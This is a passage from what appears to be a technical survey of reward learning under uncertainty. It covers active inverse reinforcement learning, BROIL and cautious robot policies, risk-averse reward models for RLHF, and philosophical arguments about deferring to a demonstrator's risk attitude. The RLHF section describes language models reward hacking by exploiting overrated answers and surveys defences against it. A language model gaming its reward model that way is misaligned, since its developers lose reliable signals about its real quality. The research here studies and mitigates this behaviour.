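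For the tail-averse courier, the result depends on when the learner asks its questions. After one main-road trip, the learner assigns a probability of 0.16 to a collision cost of 60. The loss quantile is 40 at the gate and 3.2 at the depot, so the learner asks about the gate, and the courier squeezes through. The learner is then almost certain that a collision costs 60. It treats the main-road trip as a mistake and takes the shortcut, again with a bound of 0, although this courier finds the shortcut 1 worse than the main road. If the learner first watches three main-road trips, the quantile is already 0 everywhere, so it asks no questions.

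Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify a different weakness. A state may have a high loss quantile because of a decision much later in the run, and a question about that later decision would be more useful. Their method chooses the question from which the learner should learn most about where its policy is wrong. On a 10 × 10 grid with two starting squares, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states needed at most 50 questions to reach a 90% posterior probability that the loss was below 0.1, and it did better than the earlier rule. On a grid where runs could start anywhere, the two performed about equally well.

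Bajgar and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected number of questions, the first for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators. The limit is far from practical, at about 1.5 trillion questions for a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and otherwise the same settings. The "probably" in "probably approximately correct", the PAC of the title, usually refers to probability over random data, but here it again refers to the learner's own posterior. The proof also assumes that β is known.

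A stopping rule needs a threshold that people can understand. Trinh and colleagues divide the policy loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random, so that 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than chance. If a collision has a penalty of 60, always taking the main road has a loss of 3.2 and choosing a road by coin toss has a loss of 1.6, so the ratio for always taking the main road is 2. The learner stops asking when the 95% quantile bound on this ratio falls below the chosen threshold.

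The researchers compared this rule with two simpler ones. Stopping when the policy no longer changed was often premature, because several demonstrations in a row may carry the same information. Holding back some demonstrations as a test set was about as accurate as the new rule but used more data. When the researchers made some of the demonstrations suboptimal, the new rule stopped too early less than 5% of the time until the suboptimal share reached about 20%. The older feature-matching bounds would have required between 65,000 and 3.7 million demonstrations, depending on the threshold.

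Eleven people then taught the system two simple tasks. The new rule needed demonstrations in 22% and 25% of the states, compared with 45% to 69% for the other two rules. Participants also rated its policies higher on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. Between 8% and 14% of the participants' demonstrations were suboptimal, in some cases under reward functions they had designed themselves.

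### When no demonstrator is optimal

The softmax model assumes that demonstrators' mistakes become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not use such a model. For each demonstrator, the designer specifies how far their average performance can fall short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators are within their limits. Each limit adds a linear constraint, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but not enlarge it.

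Suppose one courier always takes the main road, another always takes the shortcut, and the designer states that each courier's average cost is within 1 of the lowest possible. The limit on the first courier implies that a collision costs at least 104, and the limit on the second implies that it costs at most 144. The learner can then be sure that the detour, which costs 100, is the right choice at the gate, although it has seen neither courier there and has used no prior.

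This approach can also handle the tail-averse courier, by treating caution as a shortfall. For this courier, the main road's average cost is 3.2 above the lowest average. If the designer declares a limit of 3.2, the set contains every collision cost from 60 upwards, and the worst possible loss from taking the detour at the gate is 40, which equals the true loss. If the designer declares a limit of 1, the set starts at 104, which excludes the true cost, and the bound is 0 again. The guarantee therefore depends on the declared limits, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown. They suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance. That may work well in practice, but a limit tuned this way no longer guarantees that the true reward is in the set.

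The paper proves two results about how closely the set matches the rewards under which the best policy is optimal. In the first, the error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best policy and the demonstrators' declared limits are small. The second doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators together must rule out every badly wrong reward. The paper also constructs cases in which two likelihood-based methods stay wrong by a fixed amount while the error of its own method becomes arbitrarily small. One of those two methods uses the same kind of ranking model as Bayesian REX, but picks a single reward instead of keeping a posterior.

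In a grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The researchers measured how far from optimal the truly best policy appeared under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while for a maximum entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a test with a small language model and five arithmetic tools, where each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly, the inferred reward scored the right answer above a near miss 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The theorems assume that each demonstrator's occupancy measure is known exactly, so they don't cover the error from estimating it. In the grid test, the researchers estimated it from 100 runs per demonstrator.

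### Guarantees over the luck of the demonstrations

A frequentist guarantee limits how often a method fails when someone repeats the whole exercise with fresh demonstrations, whatever the true reward is. Abbeel and Ng's bound is of this kind. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, study a simpler problem in which each task calls for one response, such as a choice of road, rather than a sequence of actions. The learner has a list of N candidate reward functions, with values between 0 and 1, and knows that the true one is among them. To come within ε of the demonstrator's average reward with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of demonstrations proportional to

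(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The guarantee requires no prior and no model of how the demonstrator errs, and it holds for demonstrators of any quality. Lengthening the list of rewards has little effect on the guarantee, because squaring N only doubles ln N. The same rate applies even if one policy must match the demonstrator under all N rewards at once. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives an earlier result consistent with this rate, in which the learner's total shortfall over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √(T ln N), so the average shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

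Chakraborty and Ma show that the factor of 1/ε² is unavoidable in general. Suppose that only one of two responses is right, and that the demonstrator picks it with probability ½ + 2ε. Detecting this slight preference, like detecting a small bias in a coin, takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. If the demonstrator always gives a best response, on the order of 1/ε is enough. The same is true with poor demonstrators if the learner can offer two responses and be scored only on the better one. This may suit a system that writes code, but it doesn't help a courier, who can take only one road.

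For sequences of actions, many rewards fit the same behaviour, and recent frequentist work has to deal with this first. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one reward by least squares and proves finite-sample bounds on its estimation error. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also fixes a normalisation of the reward before estimating quantities such as the value of a given policy. The selected reward may not be the demonstrator's own, so these guarantees may not hold when conditions change, for example when there is ice on the shortcut. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs confidence sets for the demonstrator's reward parameters, which a designer could search for the reward under which a policy performs worst.

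Chakraborty and Ma's guarantee covers only averages, so a learner that takes the shortcut satisfies it even if the tail-averse courier keeps to the main road.

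## Choosing a policy that is cautious about the unknown reward

A loss bound evaluates an existing policy, but a learner can also use its uncertainty about the reward when it chooses the policy. The learner in the earlier example assigns probability 0.8 to a collision cost of 20, which gives the shortcut an expected cost of 4.8, and probability 0.2 to a collision cost of 200, which gives it an expected cost of 13.8.

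If this learner plans for the average reward, it takes the shortcut, which scores 6.6. But there is a one in five chance that this is the wrong road, and if so, the learner loses 3.8 on every trip.

A learner that plans for the worst reward assumes that the penalty for a collision is 200 and takes the main road. It would do the same even if the probability that the penalty is 200 were one in a million, in which case it would almost certainly be giving up 5.2 per trip for nothing.

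### A game against the reward function

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, describe worst-case planning as a game. One player chooses a policy. The other chooses the weights of known features, and tries to make that policy look as bad as possible compared with the demonstrator's. In terms of cost, the learner solves

min over π, max over w of Σ w(i) × (μ_i(π) − μ_i(π_E)),

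where μ_i is the expected total of feature i and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters.

Copying the demonstrator gives a score of zero, so the learner never has to do worse. It can do better if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature. The learner starts with equal weights on the features, computes the best policy for those weights, and shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the demonstrator. It repeats this for many rounds, then picks at random among the policies it has found. For k features, the number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's method.

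Syed and Schapire tested this on a simulated three-lane highway. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars, causing 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate exactly, while the game-playing learner drove at medium speed and hit nothing. When the demonstrator drove fast and ignored other cars, the learner kept the speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second. The method also works without a demonstrator, by maximising the worst-case reward. In that test, the car drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road.

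These gains come from knowing which features are good and which are bad. A designer who is unsure can include both a feature and its negative, but then the best achievable score is zero and the learner only imitates the demonstrator.

Brown and colleagues point out that the game can also be too cautious, because the second player may choose weights that the demonstrations contradict. In the courier's problem, the learner has to copy whichever road the courier takes, even with a thousand recorded trips. If it switches to the main road, the second player puts all the weight on main-road trips, and if it switches to the shortcut, the second player puts it all on clear shortcut trips.

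### Weighting the average against the worst beliefs

Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), which Brown and colleagues introduced, covers the range between the two extremes. It uses the posterior, so unlikely rewards count for less. Stated in costs, the learner minimises

λ E[C(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[C(π, R)],

where C(π, R) is the policy's expected total cost under reward R, and both the mean and the CVaR are taken over the posterior. At λ = 1 the learner plans for the average reward. At λ = 0 it considers only the worst share of its beliefs.

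With a worst share of 20%, the shortcut scores 6.6λ + 13.8(1 − λ), or 13.8 − 7.2λ. This is below the main road's 10 only if λ exceeds about 0.53. The objective changes the weights on the two beliefs. At λ = 0.5, the belief that a collision costs 200 gets a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.2, which is equivalent to being certain that a collision costs 128. The damage-averse courier had the same switching point, a collision cost of 124, which corresponds to λ = 0.53.

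The whole problem is a linear programme. For sampled rewards with probabilities p_i and cost functions c_i, the learner chooses an occupancy measure d, a threshold v and one extra variable z_i per reward to minimise

λ Σ p_i C_i + (1 − λ)(v + Σ p_i z_i / α), where C_i = Σ d(s, a) c_i(s, a).

The constraints are z_i ≥ C_i − v, z_i ≥ 0, d ≥ 0, and a flow condition in each state s′:

Σ d(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a).

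The first sum is over actions, the second over states and actions, and p₀ is the starting distribution. The condition ensures that the learner visits a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The earlier formula for memoryless policies then gives the policy from d.

Planning for CVaR over outcomes requires tracking the running cost, but this method does not, because each C_i is already an average over outcomes and is linear in d. For the same reason, BROIL is risk-neutral about random outcomes, even at λ = 0. On a grid of 3,600 squares, Brown and colleagues solved the programme in about two minutes on a laptop, excluding the time to sample the posterior. They compare this with the two hours that Chow and co-authors' CVaR planner took on a grid of similar size.

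Their first experiment concerns a factory that can replace a machine's parts or leave them alone. Replacing them is expensive, while leaving them alone is cheap on average but has an uncertain cost, with a tail that grows as the machine ages through four states. The researchers drew 2,000 cost functions from a prior and set the worst share to 1%. At λ = 1, the factory never replaces anything. At λ = 0, it always replaces parts in the oldest state and sometimes does so in the two states before that. It randomises because both actions have uncertain costs, and mixing them limits the harm from being wrong about either. Policies with λ below 1 had much lighter tails and slightly higher average costs.

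### From linear programmes to robots

BROIL's linear programme needs a list of every state and the transition probabilities, which a robot usually lacks. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replaced it with gradual policy updates. Their method, PG-BROIL, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy several times.
2. Score every run under each of the N sampled rewards, which gives N average costs.
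3. Find which rewards fall in the worst share for this policy.
4. Update the policy to lower its cost under all the rewards, giving those in the worst share extra weight.

Scoring the same runs under many rewards takes more computation but no extra practice, which is often the scarcer resource.

In one test, a robot could cross grey ground or go around it. Crossing had a slightly positive reward on average, but a 5% chance of an extremely large negative reward. The robot drove straight across at high λ, skirted the grey area at λ = 0.45, and almost entirely avoided it at low λ. Training became unstable near λ = 0, where the policy had a worse average and a worse CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect that rewards abruptly entering and leaving the worst share cause the instability, although the smoother entropic risk measure gave similar results.

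Other experiments tested learning from ranked demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should collect litter in a white area and stay out of the grey border. In Reacher, a robotic arm should touch a target, but a region that no demonstration entered sometimes lies in the way. The last three methods in the table use the same rankings, but one plans for the single most likely reward, one for the mean reward and one for the BROIL objective.

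| Method | TrashBot: litter collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in unknown region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The TrashBot result shows that a cautious policy can still be an active one. In the demonstrations, being in the white area correlated with a higher ranking, so the most likely reward gave white ground a small positive weight, and the robot that followed it often just stayed there. Many other plausible rewards gave white ground a negative weight, so the only way to do well under all the plausible rewards was to collect litter. RAIL, by contrast, is cautious about the tail of a single learned cost, so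 it does not protect against learning the wrong cost.

In Reacher, the mean reward favoured the unknown region, although the plausible weights ranged from −1 to +1. PG-BROIL's policy mostly avoided the region. Its lead in steps at the target was well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 60 steps.

In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while the other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. But Javed and colleagues report results for the best λ, which was 0.8 in TrashBot and 0.3 in Boxing. A user who does not know the true reward can't check which λ works best, so these results show only what the method can achieve with a good setting.

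### What to measure caution against

So far the courier's learner has measured a policy by its cost. Brown and colleagues also consider regret relative to the demonstrator, which is the policy's cost minus the demonstrator's cost under the same reward. At λ = 1, both measures always lead to the same policy, because subtracting the demonstrator's average cost shifts every policy's score equally. When the learner is cautious, the two measures can lead to different policies.

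Suppose the courier took the shortcut, and the learner's beliefs after seeing this are still 0.8 and 0.2.

| Policy and yardstick | Collision costs 20 | Collision costs 200 | Average | Worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, cost | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shortcut, cost | 4.8 | 13.8 | 6.6 | 13.8 |
| Main road, regret | 5.2 | −3.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Shortcut, regret | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main road is the safe choice when risk is measured by cost. Under regret, copying the courier by taking the shortcut carries no risk, while the main road may turn out 5.2 worse. The learner then takes the shortcut at every λ. The two measures would agree if the courier had taken the main road, because that road's cost is the same under both beliefs.

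Brown and colleagues found a similar reversal on a small grid of white and red squares. The only demonstration stayed on white squares, which left the penalty for red ones uncertain. At λ = 0, a learner that measured regret avoided every red square. One that measured total penalty took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might carry a high penalty too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. BROIL did better than two earlier methods on both average return and CVaR, but the researchers computed both figures over the same posterior that BROIL optimises. The comparison therefore shows that the optimisation works, but not that a user would prefer the result.

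Regret has a technical advantage over cost, because only differences between costs can be inferred from choices. Suppose that, in the case where a collision costs 20, the courier also counts every delivery as a fixed cost of 10. The courier's choices would stay the same, but the main road would now cost 20 in that case and the shortcut 14.8, so the shortcut would have the lower worst-20% cost and the advice would be reversed. Regret would not change, because the constant cancels. Measuring by cost therefore makes sense only if zero cost has a definite meaning under every reward, as it does when costs are repair bills and the learner must stay within a budget.

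The case for regret also depends on the demonstrator. The posterior already reflects the courier's choice, and measuring regret favours that choice a second time. This is reasonable if the courier probably knows something the model omits, or if the people affected accept what the courier does now and would object mainly to anything worse. Regret is a poor measure if the courier is careless, because the learner then treats the courier's bad habits as safe.

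The learner also has to estimate the demonstrator's cost from recordings. If ten recorded trips along the shortcut happen to include no collision, the courier's estimated cost is 4 under both beliefs. The worst-20% regret is then 9.8 for the shortcut and 6 for the main road, so the learner takes the main road at low λ after all.

A third measure is the policy loss. The main road's loss is 5.2 if a collision costs 20, and the shortcut's is 3.8 if it costs 200. A fully cautious learner takes the shortcut on about 58% of trips, which limits its loss to 2.2 in either case. Using the policy loss does not reward copying a bad demonstrator, and constants added to the reward still cancel. However, the courier's employer may find it hard to accept a route chosen at random.

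### Who sets λ and α

Taking the main road raises the average cost by 3.4 and lowers the worst-20% cost by 3.8. Whether that is a good trade depends on how cautious the learner should be when it is unsure of the courier's reward. The courier presumably knows how bad a collision would be, so the recorded choices don't show how to act under this kind of doubt, and more demonstrations wouldn't either. Someone has to choose the level of caution, and Brown and colleagues leave that to the user. They suggest more caution for a car that sees an unfamiliar object on the road than for a vacuum cleaner that sees an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.

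The worst share matters as much as λ. If the learner considers the worst half of its beliefs, the shortcut's CVaR is 8.4, and the learner chooses the shortcut even at λ = 0. The switch to the shortcut happens at a worst share of about 35%. A designer who reports only λ has therefore said little about how cautious the learner is. The choice of setting also affects other road users, who may want a different one than the courier's employer does.

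No setting protects against a reward that the posterior leaves out. In Reacher, PG-BROIL could avoid the unknown region only because its designers had included a feature for it. Without that feature, none of the sampled rewards would have distinguished the region from the rest of the table. No setting protects against a confidently wrong posterior either. The learner that mistook the tail-averse courier's caution for a high collision penalty would take the detour at the gate at every λ. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

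### Cautious reward models for language models

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. With enough training, the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking.

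Standard reward models give a single score with no measure of uncertainty, as *RewardUQ* (2026) points out. Developers usually limit the damage from reward model errors with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from a reference model's. Most RLHF implementations use this penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The penalty discourages answers that the reference model is unlikely to give, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them.

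A more direct approach lowers the reward where the reward model's estimates are uncertain. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers the worst reward within a confidence region around the learned one.

Developers often train several reward models and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that several rules for doing this are versions of the entropic risk measure, applied to beliefs about the reward. Taking the mean corresponds to no caution, and taking the lowest score to unlimited caution. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean matches the measure exactly if the beliefs follow a normal distribution.

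With other beliefs, the variance rule can be too cautious. For the courier's two beliefs and an entropic parameter of 2, the shortcut's exact score is 13.0, but the variance rule gives 19.6, which is more than the shortcut's expected cost under either belief. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as a default for small groups of reward models, which are too few to determine the finer shape of the distribution, and suggest CVaR when the tails are heavy. They also treat the choice of answer as Bayesian inference and derive an optimistic formula that raises uncertain rewards. Caution therefore does not follow from Bayes' theorem alone.

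In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) build caution into the reward model. They adjust it to give low scores to the answers it currently rates highest, while still requiring it to predict people's recorded preferences. They measure these scores relative to the scores of a reference policy's answers because, as in the courier example, comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and adding the same constant to every reward leaves those differences unchanged.

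They tested the method on summarising text, with a one-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the percentage of summaries that another language model chose over human-written ones.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 40.8 |

Training without the KL penalty failed badly with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. However, the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the best ordinary one, so on this task pessimism was mainly a substitute for the KL penalty. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward.

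Caution can also help after training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. A large prediction error indicates an unusual answer, and the method subtracts the error from the answer's score. On school mathematics problems, accuracy without this penalty peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when N was 512. With the penalty, accuracy at the same N was 81.1%.

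Using the penalty alone gave 80.3%, so most of the gain came from choosing typical answers. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the reward model was a poor guide, and ignoring it worked best. At 512 answers, the penalty alone scored 22.1%, the combination 11.0%, and the reward model alone 1.7%.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, return to the full worst case. They start from an imperfect reward, the proxy, and assume only that it has a correlation r with the true reward across the situations a reference policy visits. They then plan for the worst reward that fits. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement over the reference policy:

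r P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

P is the policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference, and χ² measures how far its occupancy measure has moved from the reference policy's. If P = 1, χ² = 2 and r = 0.9, the true reward is guaranteed to improve by at least 0.46 standard deviations. If r is 0.3 instead, the bound is −0.65, so the policy might be worse than the reference. The bound doesn't cover policies that do things the reference policy never does, since nothing limits how bad those things could be.

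The setting is again hard to choose. Liu and his co-authors report that there is no principled way to choose r, and they used values from 0.3 to 0.9 in different tasks. They also acknowledge that a very broad set of rewards makes the policy overcautious, and they narrow the set where they can by assuming known features. In their language-model test, a group of reward models improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than their own method. One likely reason is that models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

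Some methods account for uncertainty about the reward without lowering it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization For Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* guards against worst-case regret instead of worst-case value. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to produce a range of answers that score well under different plausible rewards. In tests on mathematics problems with unreliable automated judges, this approach was more robust than pessimistic combinations of the judges' scores.

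## Should the learner copy the demonstrator's risk-taking?

A learner could copy the courier's action (taking the shortcut), risk profile (the resulting distribution of outcomes) or risk attitude (how the courier weighs bad outcomes against average ones). All three lead to the same road if the learner drives exactly as well as the courier in the same conditions, but they may lead to different roads otherwise.

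Suppose a risk-neutral courier takes the shortcut with the usual 5% chance of a collision, but the learner would have a 12% chance. The learner's average cost on the shortcut would be 0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 60 = 10.72, which is more than the main road's 10.

| What the learner copies | What it does | Average cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Always takes the shortcut | 10.72 | 60 |
| Risk profile, as closely as it can | Takes the shortcut on 5 trips in 12, at random | 10.30 | 35 |
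| Risk attitude | Always takes the main road | 10 | 10 |

The learner can't match the courier's risk profile exactly, because no policy lets it finish 95% of trips at a cost of 4. The closest policy by Wasserstein distance has the courier's 5% collision rate but a higher average cost than the main road. Copying the courier's attitude to risk means doing what the courier would do with the learner's odds. A risk-neutral courier would take the main road if the chance of a collision were above 10.7%.

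Copying the demonstrator's attitude to risk can also make a learner act more boldly than the demonstrator. The tail-averse courier, who minimises the mean plus 0.2 times the CVaR at the worst 10%, keeps to the main road when collisions happen on 5% of trips. A learner with the same attitude but a collision rate of 2% would take the shortcut, because it would score 8.2 and the main road 12.

Risk-sensitive GAIL trains the learner to keep its tail risk no higher than the demonstrator's, and BROIL lets the learner be safer than the demonstrator. Copying the demonstrator's attitude to risk is more ambitious than either, because the learner must first infer that attitude from choices that several attitudes may explain.

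### The argument for deference

The case for copying the attitude has three premises:

1. The courier's attitude to risk is part of what the courier wants.
2. Reason does not require any single attitude, so the courier's is not a mistake for the learner to correct.
3. The learner acts on the courier's behalf.

If all three are true, it seems that the learner should choose as the courier would. The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the deferential view in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). She contrasts it with two other views. On the permissive view, someone choosing for another person may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own. On the other, the chooser must use one particular attitude, whoever the choice affects. Her example is a choice between losing two years of life for certain and a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble loses only 1.8 years on average, but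 if a patient prefers the certain loss, the deferential view requires a doctor deciding for them to choose it.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a Rethink Priorities report, applies the question to AI agents and distinguishes two roles. A proxy represents its user, as a lawyer or a personal assistant does, and should act as the user would. A tool only has to produce good results, so its developers can set its attitude to risk, or let users choose from a few attitudes after seeing the track record of each.

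Some researchers are already working on language models that defer to their users' risk preferences. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) proposes surveying the person or company that will use a language model, fitting a utility function to the answers, and training the model to choose as that function would. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) uses a dataset that pairs descriptions of people with their risk preferences. Both approaches assume that matching the user is the right goal, and that assumption depends on the three premises.

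### What recorded trips reveal about the courier's wishes

Clatterbuck and colleagues support the first premise with the example of Nate and Kate, who are choosing where to eat. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain of getting one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate tries the fashionable one and Kate settles for the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their values and the odds would book the same restaurant for both.

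Demonstrators' attitudes to risk clearly affect their choices, but it is less clear that a learner has to respect those attitudes. If a courier dislikes gambling with parcels in itself, a learner that gambles does the courier a disservice even when the gamble pays off. But if caution is only the courier's way of keeping costs down, the learner can keep them down another way without the courier losing anything. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* compares this kind of caution to a shopper's habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces, which nobody has a duty to respect. The paper allows that risk attitudes may matter more than that, perhaps as part of a person's character, but a cautious person might still be happy with a more daring representative.

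The reason for a demonstrator's attitude to risk can also stop applying when a machine takes over the task. A courier who avoids the shortcut because driving it is frightening may not object to a self-driving van taking it with nobody inside.

Studies of driving suggest many people do not want a machine to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. The students later rode as passengers in simulated autonomous cars with four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. Nobody told them that one of the styles was theirs. They typically preferred a more defensive style than their own, and tended to think their preferred style was closest to how they drove.

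Other studies had similar results. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports a survey of 352 people in which most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. In a simulator experiment described in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. That paper adds that people may accept bolder driving as they come to trust the technology. However, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites studies on both sides.

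Passengers may like a defensive style partly because it is smoother, so risk may not fully explain these results. But they are still a good reason not to copy how people drive, and they suggest that recordings of people driving may not show the attitude to risk that those people want from their car. The 2026 paper's remedy is to collect feedback while the system is driving, when people can react to the risks it takes.

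Luck can also distort the recordings. A courier who has made 20 trips by the shortcut has a 36% chance of never having had a collision, and may use the road because it seems safe. A learner would repeat this mistake if it copied the courier's choice of road, but not if it copied the courier's attitude to risk and applied it to the true odds.

Choosing demonstrators by their results makes this worse. Suppose a company ranks its couriers by average cost over 20 trips and trains the learner on the best ones. Even if the shortcut were the worse road, with a 12% chance of a collision on each trip for everyone, about 8% of the couriers who used it would have no collisions and an average cost of 4. They would rank above every courier who used the main road, so the learner would train on lucky risk-takers.

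Clatterbuck and colleagues warn against records that contain only successes. If the company deletes every trip that ended in a collision, the shortcut appears to have a cost of 4 every time, and a learner that minimises either the mean or CVaR will take it. In the same records, a courier who keeps to the main road seems to accept an extra cost of 6 per trip without avoiding any risk. The learner might then wrongly conclude that the courier is obeying a rule.

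### Which attitudes are reasonable

Some decision theorists reject the second premise. They hold that a rational person always maximises expected value, and so is no more cautious than the outcomes themselves justify. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite lottery experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which only 13% to 29% of participants were risk-neutral, depending on the conditions, while 56% to 81% were risk-averse. A learner that imposed risk neutrality would therefore overrule most of its users on a question that philosophers have not settled, although these figures don't prove that caution is rational.

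Even if the second premise is true, it doesn't show that the learner should copy the courier's attitude to risk. If several attitudes are reasonable, the learner has no grounds for correcting the courier's, but a designer could also give the learner a different reasonable attitude without making a mistake. The reason to prefer the courier's attitude has to come from the learner's role as the courier's representative.

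People can reasonably disagree about how much risk to take, but only within limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an autonomous car should not adopt the attitude of someone who drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit and cuts across lanes. They also question whether a developer should offer a financial assistant that would put all of a client's money into lottery tickets. One of their options is "deference with guardrails", in which the system matches its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable. This requires someone other than the user to decide which attitudes are unreasonable.

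A single person may also have more than one attitude to risk. People buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Investors may refuse each risky investment an adviser suggests and still want as much money as possible at retirement. In model portfolios that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 with a conservative mix, which had a maximum loss of 14%, and $892,000 with an aggressive one, which had a maximum loss of 44%. An adviser who defers to the client's caution about each investment goes against the client's wishes for retirement, so the adviser must choose which to follow.

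### Acting for one person at another's risk

The learner may serve someone other than the demonstrator. For example, a company might train a learner on recordings of hired couriers and sell it to shops. If the learner acts for a shop, the third premise supports copying the shop's attitude to risk, not the couriers'.

Risks to bystanders are a more serious problem. Suppose a collision costs the courier 60 and residents along the shortcut another 100. The courier still saves 3.2 per trip on average by taking the shortcut, but the residents lose 5, so the total expected cost is 11.8, compared with 10 by the main road. The courier's relaxed attitude to risk does not give the residents a reason to accept this.

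Copying a cautious person can endanger others too. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that copies its owner's caution about being late. It drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit because that gives the best chance of arriving on time, which endangers everyone else on the road.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary driving may well meet this condition, since most people who live near roads also benefit from them. A shortcut past a school that saves money for one delivery company probably does not. The argument for deference is therefore strongest when the courier alone would bear the harm from a bad outcome. When others would bear it, what matters is which risks they would accept, and the demonstrations contain no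 evidence about that.

Whether or not they have a duty to, people do not reliably defer to the person they are choosing for, even when that person bears the risk. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a meta-analysis which found that people's predictions of what others would choose were largely unrelated to what they chose on the others' behalf. Whether people were more or less cautious for others than for themselves depended on the setting.

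### Reasons to be more cautious than the courier

A learner often has to act before it has learned the courier's attitude to risk. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) proposes using a person's own attitude if it is known, and otherwise assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In an example of Buchak's that Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, the driver of a carpool finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to leave on time.

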